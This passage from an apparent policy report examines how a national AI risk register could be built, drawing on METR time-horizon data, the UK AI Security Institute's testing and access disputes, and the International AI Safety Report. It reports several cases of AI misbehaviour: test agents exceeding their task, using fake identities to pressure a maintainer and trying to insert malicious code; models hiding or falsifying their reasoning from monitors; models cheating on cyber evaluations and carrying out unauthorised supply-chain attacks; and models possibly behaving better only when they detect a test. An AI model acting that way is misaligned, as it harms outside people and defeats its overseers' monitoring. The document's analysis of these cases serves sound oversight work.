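Every entry can already state how confident its author is in the score and what evidence would change it, because this takes honesty about what is missing, not new data. The forecasts mentioned earlier suggest what that evidence might be. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, which on the UK scale is the difference between band 1 and the boundary of bands 2 and 3. An entry on this risk could therefore list specific signs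 of rapid progress that would require the author to score it again.

### The case for a register without probabilities

If likelihood is so hard to estimate, the author could leave it out and list only hazards and evidence. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* already does this. Ofcom's risk profiles in effect do the same, leaving the rating to each company. Bengio and colleagues take a similar approach, setting out what researchers know about each risk and where the gaps are. Their report responds to what they call the "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

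A register of this kind could be quicker to write, because the author could publish testers' discovery of a dangerous ability without first getting a panel to agree on a probability. It would also be easier to defend. A developer could argue for months about whether the chance of an attack is 4% or 12%, but would find it harder to dispute that its model completed a simulated attack in three attempts out of ten. People also tend to repeat numbers without their assumptions. Local planners who adapt the national register, for example, might copy "band 3" but omit the explanation that it assumed four attempts.

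An entry without likelihoods makes it harder for readers to set priorities. The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation and bioweapons in four pages, but it would give little help to a minister with money to address only one of them. The minister would still have to guess privately which was more probable, and nobody else could examine that guess. An emergency planner also couldn't compare an AI risk with a flood or a pandemic, which is the main purpose of a national scale.

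The register should probably treat likelihood differently from entry to entry. For AI-assisted fraud or attacks on infrastructure, where people can count at least some of the events, the author could publish a likelihood band with the calculation behind it. For loss of control, the author could mark the likelihood "not scored" and give the evidence, the severity and the findings that would prompt a score.

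Developers and ministers could easily read the label "not scored" as "unlikely", much as some platforms treated missing data as a good sign in their assessments for Ofcom. To prevent that, the register's rules would have to require both groups to prepare for an unscored catastrophic risk as if its likelihood were high, until somebody produced evidence that it was low.

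## How far behind developers would a government register run?

A register would run behind developers because officials would need time to find out what a new model can do, and then more time to update the register. To shorten the first delay, a government needs the developers' cooperation or a law that compels it. It can shorten the second by changing its own procedures.

### From training to release

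| Stage | What the developer knows | What outsiders usually know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The data, computing power and methods, and the model's early test scores | Whatever the company announces |
| Internal use | Full test results, how staff use the model and what goes wrong | What the company shows to testers it has chosen, plus leaks |
| Release | How customers use and misuse the model on the company's own services | The company's published results, and anything people find by testing the model themselves |
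| Wide use | The same, except for copies that people run on their own computers | Reports from victims, police and businesses |

Outsiders know least during training and internal use, which evidence like Ofcom's doesn't cover.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). An official who relied on public information would have learned of the model's abilities only when the public did. OpenAI must have had the model for some time by then, but the manuscripts don't show how long.

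OpenAI also chose which ability to show. The manuscripts are good evidence that the model can do mathematics, but an electricity company can't tell from them whether the same model could break into its control systems.

A month later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios on OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had already used one such model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

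The article would give officials good reason to ask questions, but it is a poor basis for a register entry. Its sources are anonymous, and they give no test or score to support their general claims about the models. An official with pre-release access might already have known more, but a register author without that access would have had little else to go on.

Mills also reported a debate inside both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Releasing a model currently limits the learning delay, because anybody can then test it. If a company never released its strongest model, the delay could last as long as the company liked, unless it had to report internal use. Unreleased models could still harm people outside the company. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models.

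### How long is the learning delay?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, provides a rough figure. It rates each model by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. In May 2026 METR put public models at about 12 hours and the companies' internal models at 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Horizons were then doubling about every 129 days, so public models would have needed seven or eight weeks to get from 12 hours to 16. The real gap may have been longer, because METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

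The delay continues after a model's release. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can come much later. METR doesn't evaluate every model, and in May it had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. It tests some models before release but publishes their time horizons only once the models are public, so a tester may know something important that the register's author doesn't. Tests can also understate what a model can do, so even officials who learn a result early may get a figure that is too low.

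An author who could see only public models might also misjudge how fast models were improving. Anthropic combines many test scores into a single index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest one sudden jump with no lasting change of pace, an explanation that the unreleased models' scores rule out.

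A similar disagreement arose earlier over one model, Claude Mythos. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes how the model appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. Outside estimates on a comparable public index put it on the existing trend. An official with only the public index would have had no reason to bring forward the next revision.

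Even an author with full access may be unable to publish what it sees. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for the study behind the 1.9-fold estimate, including scores for internal models and interviews with staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. A government body working on those terms could change a score in its register, but often couldn't show readers the reasons for the change.

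Companies don't always redact so much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

### What governments know first

Governments know more than developers about the targets of an attack, and sometimes about the hazard itself. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the US government holds classified data on chemical and biological weapons. US national laboratories have worked on using this data to test AI models, and the country's nuclear security agency evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. A developer without the classified data can see that its model has given a detailed answer about a weapon, but may not be able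 to tell whether the answer would work. Officials could therefore discover a hazard in a company's model before the company does.

Each critical infrastructure sector in the United States also has a federal agency responsible for it. CSET suggests that the Department of Homeland Security could use its links with those agencies to prepare for emergencies that begin with AI and spread between sectors.

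Knowledge of attackers is more evenly divided between developers and government. OpenAI, which monitors attack activity with Microsoft, can see what a suspicious customer asks its models to do, while an intelligence agency may know who the customer is and what else the customer's group is planning. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't see how they use it. Agencies can't always share what they know, because doing so could reveal their sources.

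A developer can be the first to see a model's abilities without understanding them. Mills reported that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff were later surprised by the acceleration they found at Anthropic.

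Even when a result surprises a developer, the developer sees it before anyone else, but its lead in judging what the result means is much smaller. Competent officials with the same raw results could sometimes interpret them better than the company, especially when the company would rather not find a problem.

### Who could fill in each field

| Field of an entry | What a developer can supply | What a government can supply |
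| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard and capability needed | Test results, including those for unreleased models | Results of tests that need classified knowledge |
| Who or what causes the harm | Suspicious activity on its own services | Intelligence on criminals, terrorists and hostile states |
| Path from model to harm | How the model behaves when it works alone | Weak points in infrastructure and lessons from past attacks |
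| Existing safeguards | Refusals, monitoring and checks on customers | The defences of hospitals, banks and power companies |
| Likelihood | How often the model succeeds in tests | How many attackers are likely to try, and how often |
| Severity | Little, except for damage to its own systems | Estimates from emergency planners |
| Confidence, and what would change the score | Known weaknesses in its tests; what it expects of its next model | Gaps in its intelligence; signs that an attack is coming |

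A government could fill in about half of the entry for an attack on the electricity grid without the developer's help. It could fill in much less of the entry for loss of control, which would probably begin inside a developer's own computers. There may be no criminal group for an intelligence agency to watch, and no hospital or power station involved until the model gets out. Officials could estimate how much damage an escaped model might do, but they would depend on the developer for almost everything else.

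### How much models change between revisions

METR's time horizon also helps estimate the effect of the revision delay. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR update, November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, after *t* months it is 2^(*t*/3.6) times as long as at the start.

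| Time between revisions | Growth in the horizon | A comparable period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | Ofcom's small revision for cyberflashing and self-harm |
| 12 months | 10-fold | |
| Nearly 14 months | 14-fold | From the Online Safety Act becoming law to Ofcom's first register |

Ofcom worked quickly by the standards of British regulation and had started gathering evidence before the Act passed. If it had been writing about frontier AI, the models in its first register could still have been 14 times behind by this measure.

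The two delays add up. Suppose officials learn of a model's abilities two months late, spend six months drafting and consulting, and publish once a year. At publication, their evidence is eight months old and the horizon has grown 4.7-fold. Just before the next edition, the evidence is 20 months old and the horizon has grown 47-fold. If developers told officials everything immediately, the 47-fold figure would fall only to 32-fold. If officials still learned two months late but drafted in one month and published every quarter, it would fall to 3.2-fold.

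For models that officials eventually hear about anyway, faster drafting would do more than better access to keep the register current. Access matters most for models and incidents that would otherwise stay secret.

A forecast from the start of 2026 shows how quickly an annual document can go out of date. On 14 January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The new measurement was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), but a register published in January would have needed at least a warning note by spring.

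The 3.6-month doubling time is also an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If 3.6 months is wrong by 10%, the horizon grows between 8-fold and 13-fold in a year, which is still too fast for an annual register. The horizons were less certain than the doubling time, and one kind of systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equal to about four months of growth at the current pace.

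### What the time horizon leaves out

A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't make a model ten times as capable, let alone ten times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of heating.

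METR's tasks are also unlike most work. They mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, they come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the result. METR reports that models do worse on messier tasks. Its newer tests included designing an evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best models had improved at this over the year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

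*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A register that relied on METR's measure alone could therefore badly overstate what models do in ordinary use.

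How much this matters depends on the hazard. Breaking into a computer system is fairly similar to METR's tasks, because in both cases it is clear whether the attempt succeeded. Making a pathogen and committing fraud are less similar, because the first requires laboratory work and the second requires deceiving real people. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. A register would need separate evidence for its biological entries and shouldn't assume that those risks also double every 3.6 months.

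Risk also tends to rise in jumps. Suppose that breaking into an electricity operator would take a skilled person 40 hours. While the horizon grew from one hour to ten, the register's entry on such attacks would hardly have changed, because models still failed at most 40-hour attacks. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on the study's new tasks. If the attack resembled those tasks and the trend continued, the horizon would pass 40 hours in about two months. An annual register published today could describe such attacks as beyond most models' ability, and be wrong for the remaining ten months of the year it covers.

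### Can the list stay stable while the evidence changes?

A good reply to these calculations is that hazards change much more slowly than capabilities. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) listed the dangerous abilities that developers ought to report, including cyberattacks, biological capabilities, weapons development, deception, long-term planning and seeking power. A list written today would have much the same headings, even though models have become far more capable.

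A government could therefore revise the list of hazards once a year, with a full consultation, and update the evidence under each heading every month. Experts and companies would argue in advance about the scenarios and scoring rules, but not about each new test result. For example, they might agree to raise the likelihood of an attack on the grid by one band if any model completed a simulated attack in three attempts out of ten. When a model did so, the government could change the score that week.

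METR already updates its evidence in roughly this way. It put its page of time horizons online in February 2026 and updated it five times in the next three months. One update corrected a statistical mistake, and METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours, down from the 14.5 it first reported, according to Metavert. Frequent updates will contain more errors than an annual report checked by several committees, but they let the author correct an error within weeks, as long as the author dates and explains each change.

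A stable list can omit a whole category, though. Kolt and colleagues give the example of the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts didn't address foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes). Monthly updates wouldn't have helped, because there would have been no heading to put the evidence under. The register's author would need the power to add a provisional entry within days and consult on it afterwards.

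Some discoveries would also affect many entries at once. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. Mills reported that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version. If so, every entry that counts this monitoring as an existing safeguard overrates it, and the author would have to rescore all those entries.

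Frequent updates would shorten only the revision delay. A monthly register that covered only public models would have missed OpenAI's mathematical model until the company chose to reveal it. Each entry should therefore give the date of its newest evidence and state whether that evidence includes unreleased models, so that an emergency planner can judge whether a low score reflects low risk or old evidence.

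## Could the UK AI Security Institute write it?

AISI already tests some models before their release, so it would start with more evidence than an author who had only public sources. It also works closely with the government's cyber security and defence scientists, who know things about attackers that developers don't. But AISI sees unreleased models only when their developers allow it, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of those developers to stop giving it access.

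### A research body without powers

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and later narrowed its remit and renamed it. No Act of Parliament created it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, explain that AISI can't compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this. Widening its remit would take only a political decision, so ministers could quickly give AISI the job of writing a register, and later ministers could take it away just as quickly.

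Bloomberg describes AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Its salaries are still lower than the private sector's, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. Its leadership changes often. Adam Beaumont was director in December 2025, and Henry de Zoete had the job by September 2026. A register's author must be able to explain its risk scores years later, so AISI would need to record its reasons carefully.

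AISI would also need a different kind of employee, someone to answer objections to the register as Ofcom's staff did. AISI's researchers are good at finding out what a model can do, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them. If the researchers spent half the year answering letters from trade bodies, they would produce less new evidence for the register.

### What AISI does with a model

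Developers give AISI access through an API, which lets researchers send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI sometimes gets this access before a model's release, and sometimes to a version with different safeguards from the public one.

The researchers then run several kinds of test. The simplest are sets of questions that a computer marks. In longer tasks, the model writes instructions for a laboratory experiment or tries to break into a simulated computer network. Experts also attack the model's safeguards. In some studies, volunteers attempt a task with or without the model to show how much it helps them. AISI normally runs each automated task ten times, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time.

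Developers also let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, as AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 explains. An ordinary customer can test the model only with its filters on. Tests without the filters better show what someone could do if they got round the filters or stole the model.

AISI's access is limited, though. It often can't fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples), and it doesn't always give a model as much computing power as a determined attacker might. When its researchers spent two weeks improving the tools around one leading model, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A register should therefore treat most of AISI's scores as minimum estimates of what a model can do.

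After testing, AISI tells the developer what it found. Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI also has some knowledge of how AI companies use AI internally. In July 2026, it published early lessons from attacking the companies' internal monitoring systems.

The UK government has memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, which include commitments to work with AISI. Google DeepMind has a research partnership with AISI that covers shared data and joint publications, and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to collaborate on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Such memorandums are usually statements of intent that a court wouldn't enforce. Beaumont's list of partners also doesn't include Meta or xAI.

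AISI doesn't need the developer's agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download one. In 2026 it tested several from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3.

### The nearest thing to a first draft

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of tests on more than 30 models. It covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, models working alone, loss of control, safeguards, and effects on society. In its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government describes the report as a "clear, authoritative picture" of what frontier AI can do and promises to use it to inform policy. The table gives some of the main results.

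| Area | Earlier result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert over an hour | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | Worse than experts with PhDs in 2022 | Up to 60% better than the experts' score in 2025 |
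| Simplified steps that a model would need to copy itself across the internet | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes for one model | Over 7 hours for a model released six months later |

The last row shows how much safeguards can improve, but AISI still defeated the safeguards of every system it tested. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. The strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into them.

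One biology study comes close to what a register needs. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for people with an AI model as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rates differ by a smaller factor than the odds. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the result would imply a success rate of about 34% in the AI group, with a confidence interval of 24% to 47%.

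That is good evidence for an entry's "capability needed" field, though not for its likelihood. AISI itself cautions that the report isn't a forecast.

A register entry needs nine fields. The report has enough information to fill in the hazard and capability fields, much of the existing safeguards field, and some of the confidence field. It contains very little about who might cause the harm, and it gives no scores for likelihood or severity.

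AISI also doesn't name the models or companies behind its results. This matters little for the general trend in biology but much more for safeguards, because some companies defend their models far better than others. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers couldn't tell from the report which one's models are easier to attack.

AISI studies social effects that are closely tied to what models can do, and leaves out more diffuse economic and environmental ones. Its report covers persuasion, emotional dependence and AI agents that move money, but not lost jobs or biased decisions, both of which appear in the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. AISI also publishes reassuring results when it has them, which gives readers more reason to trust its warnings. In one experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine, and were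 no more likely to believe misinformation.

### How quickly the scores went out of date

In December 2025 AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic cyberattacks that take many steps. Less than five months later, it announced that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. The Trends Report had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and called this an upper bound. By May 2026 AISI said that the length was doubling every few months and that the doubling had sped up.

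AISI also found new problems with its own measurements. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. That summer it also showed that the usual limits on computing power affect both the scores of individual models and how fast the frontier seems to move.

AISI's comparison of open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers, may be the most useful of the 2026 results for a register. In July, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

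This estimate gives an emergency planner a rough deadline. If a closed model released in January can carry out an attack on an electricity operator, the operator should expect criminals to be able to download a similar model and remove its safeguards between May and August. Until then, filters and customer checks on the first model might protect the operator. The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and the gap could be quite different in biology.

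AISI can evidently produce new evidence quickly, but it published each of these findings separately on its blog. It has promised regular editions of the Trends Report, though its blog had listed no second edition by the end of October 2026. A reader who wanted to know the current state of a risk still had to find the right posts and work out which parts of the report they replaced, work that a register's author would do.

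### Seventeen days without new models

The trouble over access began with Mythos 5.1. On 9 September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had not received the model, Anthropic's newest, and that this was the first time it had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to give others access.

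On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

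The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher, in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), writes that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the reversal, and that AISI also regained access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but American-owned.

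Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so AISI probably went without the company's newest models for at least a month.

A delay of 17 days does little harm to a register by itself. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 11% in that time, much less than it grows while officials draft and consult. A register's author should worry more about how easily AISI lost its access. The White House overrode AISI's agreements with companies that were apparently willing to let it test their models, and doesn't seem to have needed a law or a formal order to do so. AISI got its access back because a minister persuaded the Americans, which may not work next time.

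The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of a legal right to test models among its ten gaps, but such a right would solve only part of this problem. Britain could ban the sale of a model in the country until AISI had tested it. That threat would have put little pressure on Anthropic over Mythos 5.1, because the company wasn't offering it to British customers.

If the ban had lasted, AISI could still have tested open-weight models, which by its own figures are roughly four to seven months behind closed models at cyberattacks. It could also have tested closed models once they were on sale in Britain, though probably with their filters switched on. A long ban would therefore have left its cyber entries out of date but not empty. It would have harmed the entry on loss of control more, because that entry depends on knowing what happens inside the companies.

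### When AISI's own test went wrong

AISI lost more time on its riskiest cyber tests because of an accident in its own testing. In late July 2026 it ran a cyber security challenge 122 times, using seven models. In ten of those runs, AI agents went beyond their task and took action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

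AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Some of the agents also had faulty instructions that made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. No system monitored the runs specifically for this kind of behaviour, but AISI's general security monitoring eventually raised an alarm, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

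AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. The institute could now resume most of its evaluation work.

The pause lasted about two months and overlapped with the dispute over access. For most of September, AISI could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on the new American models even with the White House's approval. In any register that relied on one testing body, an accident there could stop new evidence from reaching several entries at once. The register's author could reduce this risk by arranging for a second tester, such as METR, to take over.

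The incident also produced evidence for a register, because it was the clearest case AISI had seen of a model deceiving real people without being instructed to. But an entry couldn't use ten runs out of 122, or 8%, as a likelihood, because the conditions were very different from ordinary use and the 19 actions weren't independent. Most of them came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

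### Would AISI publish bad news?

AISI has a reason to soften its criticism of developers. If it publishes a finding that damages a company's sales, the company can decline to share its next model, and AISI cannot force it to. AISI's researchers know how much their work depends on access, and could start choosing milder words without being threatened or discussing it among themselves.

The public record contains little sign of this. On 28 September 2026, four days after Politico's report, AISI announced that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains (tampering with software that other people will then install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI's access was in doubt at the time, and it could have delayed the announcement if it had wanted to please OpenAI.

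AISI has also disagreed with Anthropic. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the news that its access was back, AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did in July. AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved, which a company would much rather have customers believe, or because the models realised they were in a test.

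AISI's prompt disclosure of the July incident is weaker evidence of its candour than its disclosure of the GPT-6 Astra finding. The incident might well have come out anyway, because AISI had to notify GitHub, which hosted the software project, and the agents had already approached members of the public. The Astra finding came from simulations, so AISI could have kept it quiet much more easily.

However, AISI's blog summaries had named only five of the more than 30 models it had tested by the end of 2025: three versions of Claude Opus and Sonnet from 2025, an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1. AISI may have had good reasons for leaving out the rest, such as protecting details that could help an attacker, and developers sometimes publish outside testers' findings themselves. But outsiders can't tell whether the unnamed models had worse results than the named ones, or whether AISI has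 suppressed any findings completely.

AISI could make withheld results easier to notice by publishing a dated list of every model it tests. A reader who saw that AISI had tested a model in March and published nothing by September could ask why. Companies might object to revealing that an unreleased model exists, but AISI could add each model to the list when it was released.

Pressure from ministers could be harder to detect than pressure from companies. AISI is part of the government, and a minister has worked to persuade the White House to restore AISI's access. That minister's successor might not welcome a register entry that listed an American company's model as a serious danger to Britain, particularly during trade talks. There is no public evidence that ministers have applied such pressure.

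### AISI on the five tests

| Test | Result | Main reason | What would improve it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Good but insecure | It tests some models before release with their filters off, but has no right to do so | A legal right, and an understanding with Washington |
| Expertise | Strong | It designs its own tests and has found weaknesses in every system | Better pay, and staff who can judge likelihood and severity |
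| Independence | Mixed | It has published unwelcome findings, but needs developers' goodwill and ministers' support | Legal protection for its decisions about what to publish |
| Speed | Fast for single findings, slow for the whole picture | It publishes several results a month, but had produced one Trends Report by October 2026 | A team that keeps every entry up to date |
| Legal effect | None | Developers may ignore its findings | A law requiring developers to take account of the register |

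The best argument for AISI is that it can combine two kinds of private information. It can test developers' models, and the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence scientists can tell it about attackers and their likely targets. For the entry on attacks against an electricity operator, AISI could measure how often a model succeeds in a simulated attack, then ask colleagues with security clearance how many groups are likely to attempt a real one.

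AISI doesn't want to become a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, it described practices that it thinks developers urgently need, but stated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". According to Butcher, Narayan was due to warn in a speech the same day that the leading companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The minister's and the institute's positions could both hold if another body made the rules.

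Giving AISI's register legal force could reduce the access to developers that makes the register worth reading. Developers now show AISI their weaknesses partly because AISI helps to fix them and can't punish anyone. If each finding could create a legal duty, a company's lawyers would want to check what its engineers shared, and some would advise sharing less. A legal right to test models would overcome an outright refusal, but it would do much less to make engineers volunteer that something odd had happened during training.

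The government could therefore divide the work. AISI would write the fields on hazards, capabilities and safeguards, much as it does already. Departments that score floods and cyberattacks for the National Risk Register would add likelihood and severity, and a separate body would decide what to publish and which entries developers had to act on. AISI's researchers could then truthfully tell a company that another body decided whether to publish an embarrassing result. This would be slower than letting AISI do everything, so the publishing body would need a short deadline for urgent findings, perhaps two weeks.

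## Could the International AI Safety Report serve as the register?

AISI lost access to new American models for weeks after one request from the White House. The *International AI Safety Report* does not depend on such access, because it involves no testing and draws on evidence that others have published. The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what harm it could cause.

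### Who writes it, and who can change it

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Under the procedures that the UK government (2024) published in February 2024, the writers should try to reach consensus and explain where and why experts disagree, and they may record any dissenting views that remain. The government modelled these principles partly on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments.

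More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The full draft then went to a group of senior researchers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to an advisory panel. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated one panel member. The members gave only technical feedback, although the UK government, in its *International AI Safety Report* notice, also expects them to promote the findings in their own countries.

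The report's writers have full discretion over its content. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part as reviewers, so they could point out a mistake about their models but couldn't delete a finding they disliked. The contributors hold very different views of AI. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will unfold slowly. Neither has to agree with every sentence, but with both involved, a company would find it hard to dismiss the report as the work of one camp.

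The report is less independent of the British government than of the developers. Nine of the 14 people in its secretariat work at AISI, and the Crown owns the copyright. Ministers can't dictate any of its text, but they could withdraw their support from the next edition.

### How old the evidence is

The 2026 edition came out on 3 February and covers evidence that appeared before December 2025. A delay of about two months is short for a document with so many reviewers. But that evidence is now at least a year old, and some statements based on it are no longer true.

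Two of the report's statements, for example, were correct when written but have since become outdated. One table lists things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving mathematics problems that need new insight. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Mills reported for Axios. According to the chapter on cyberattacks, nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack entirely on its own. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure.

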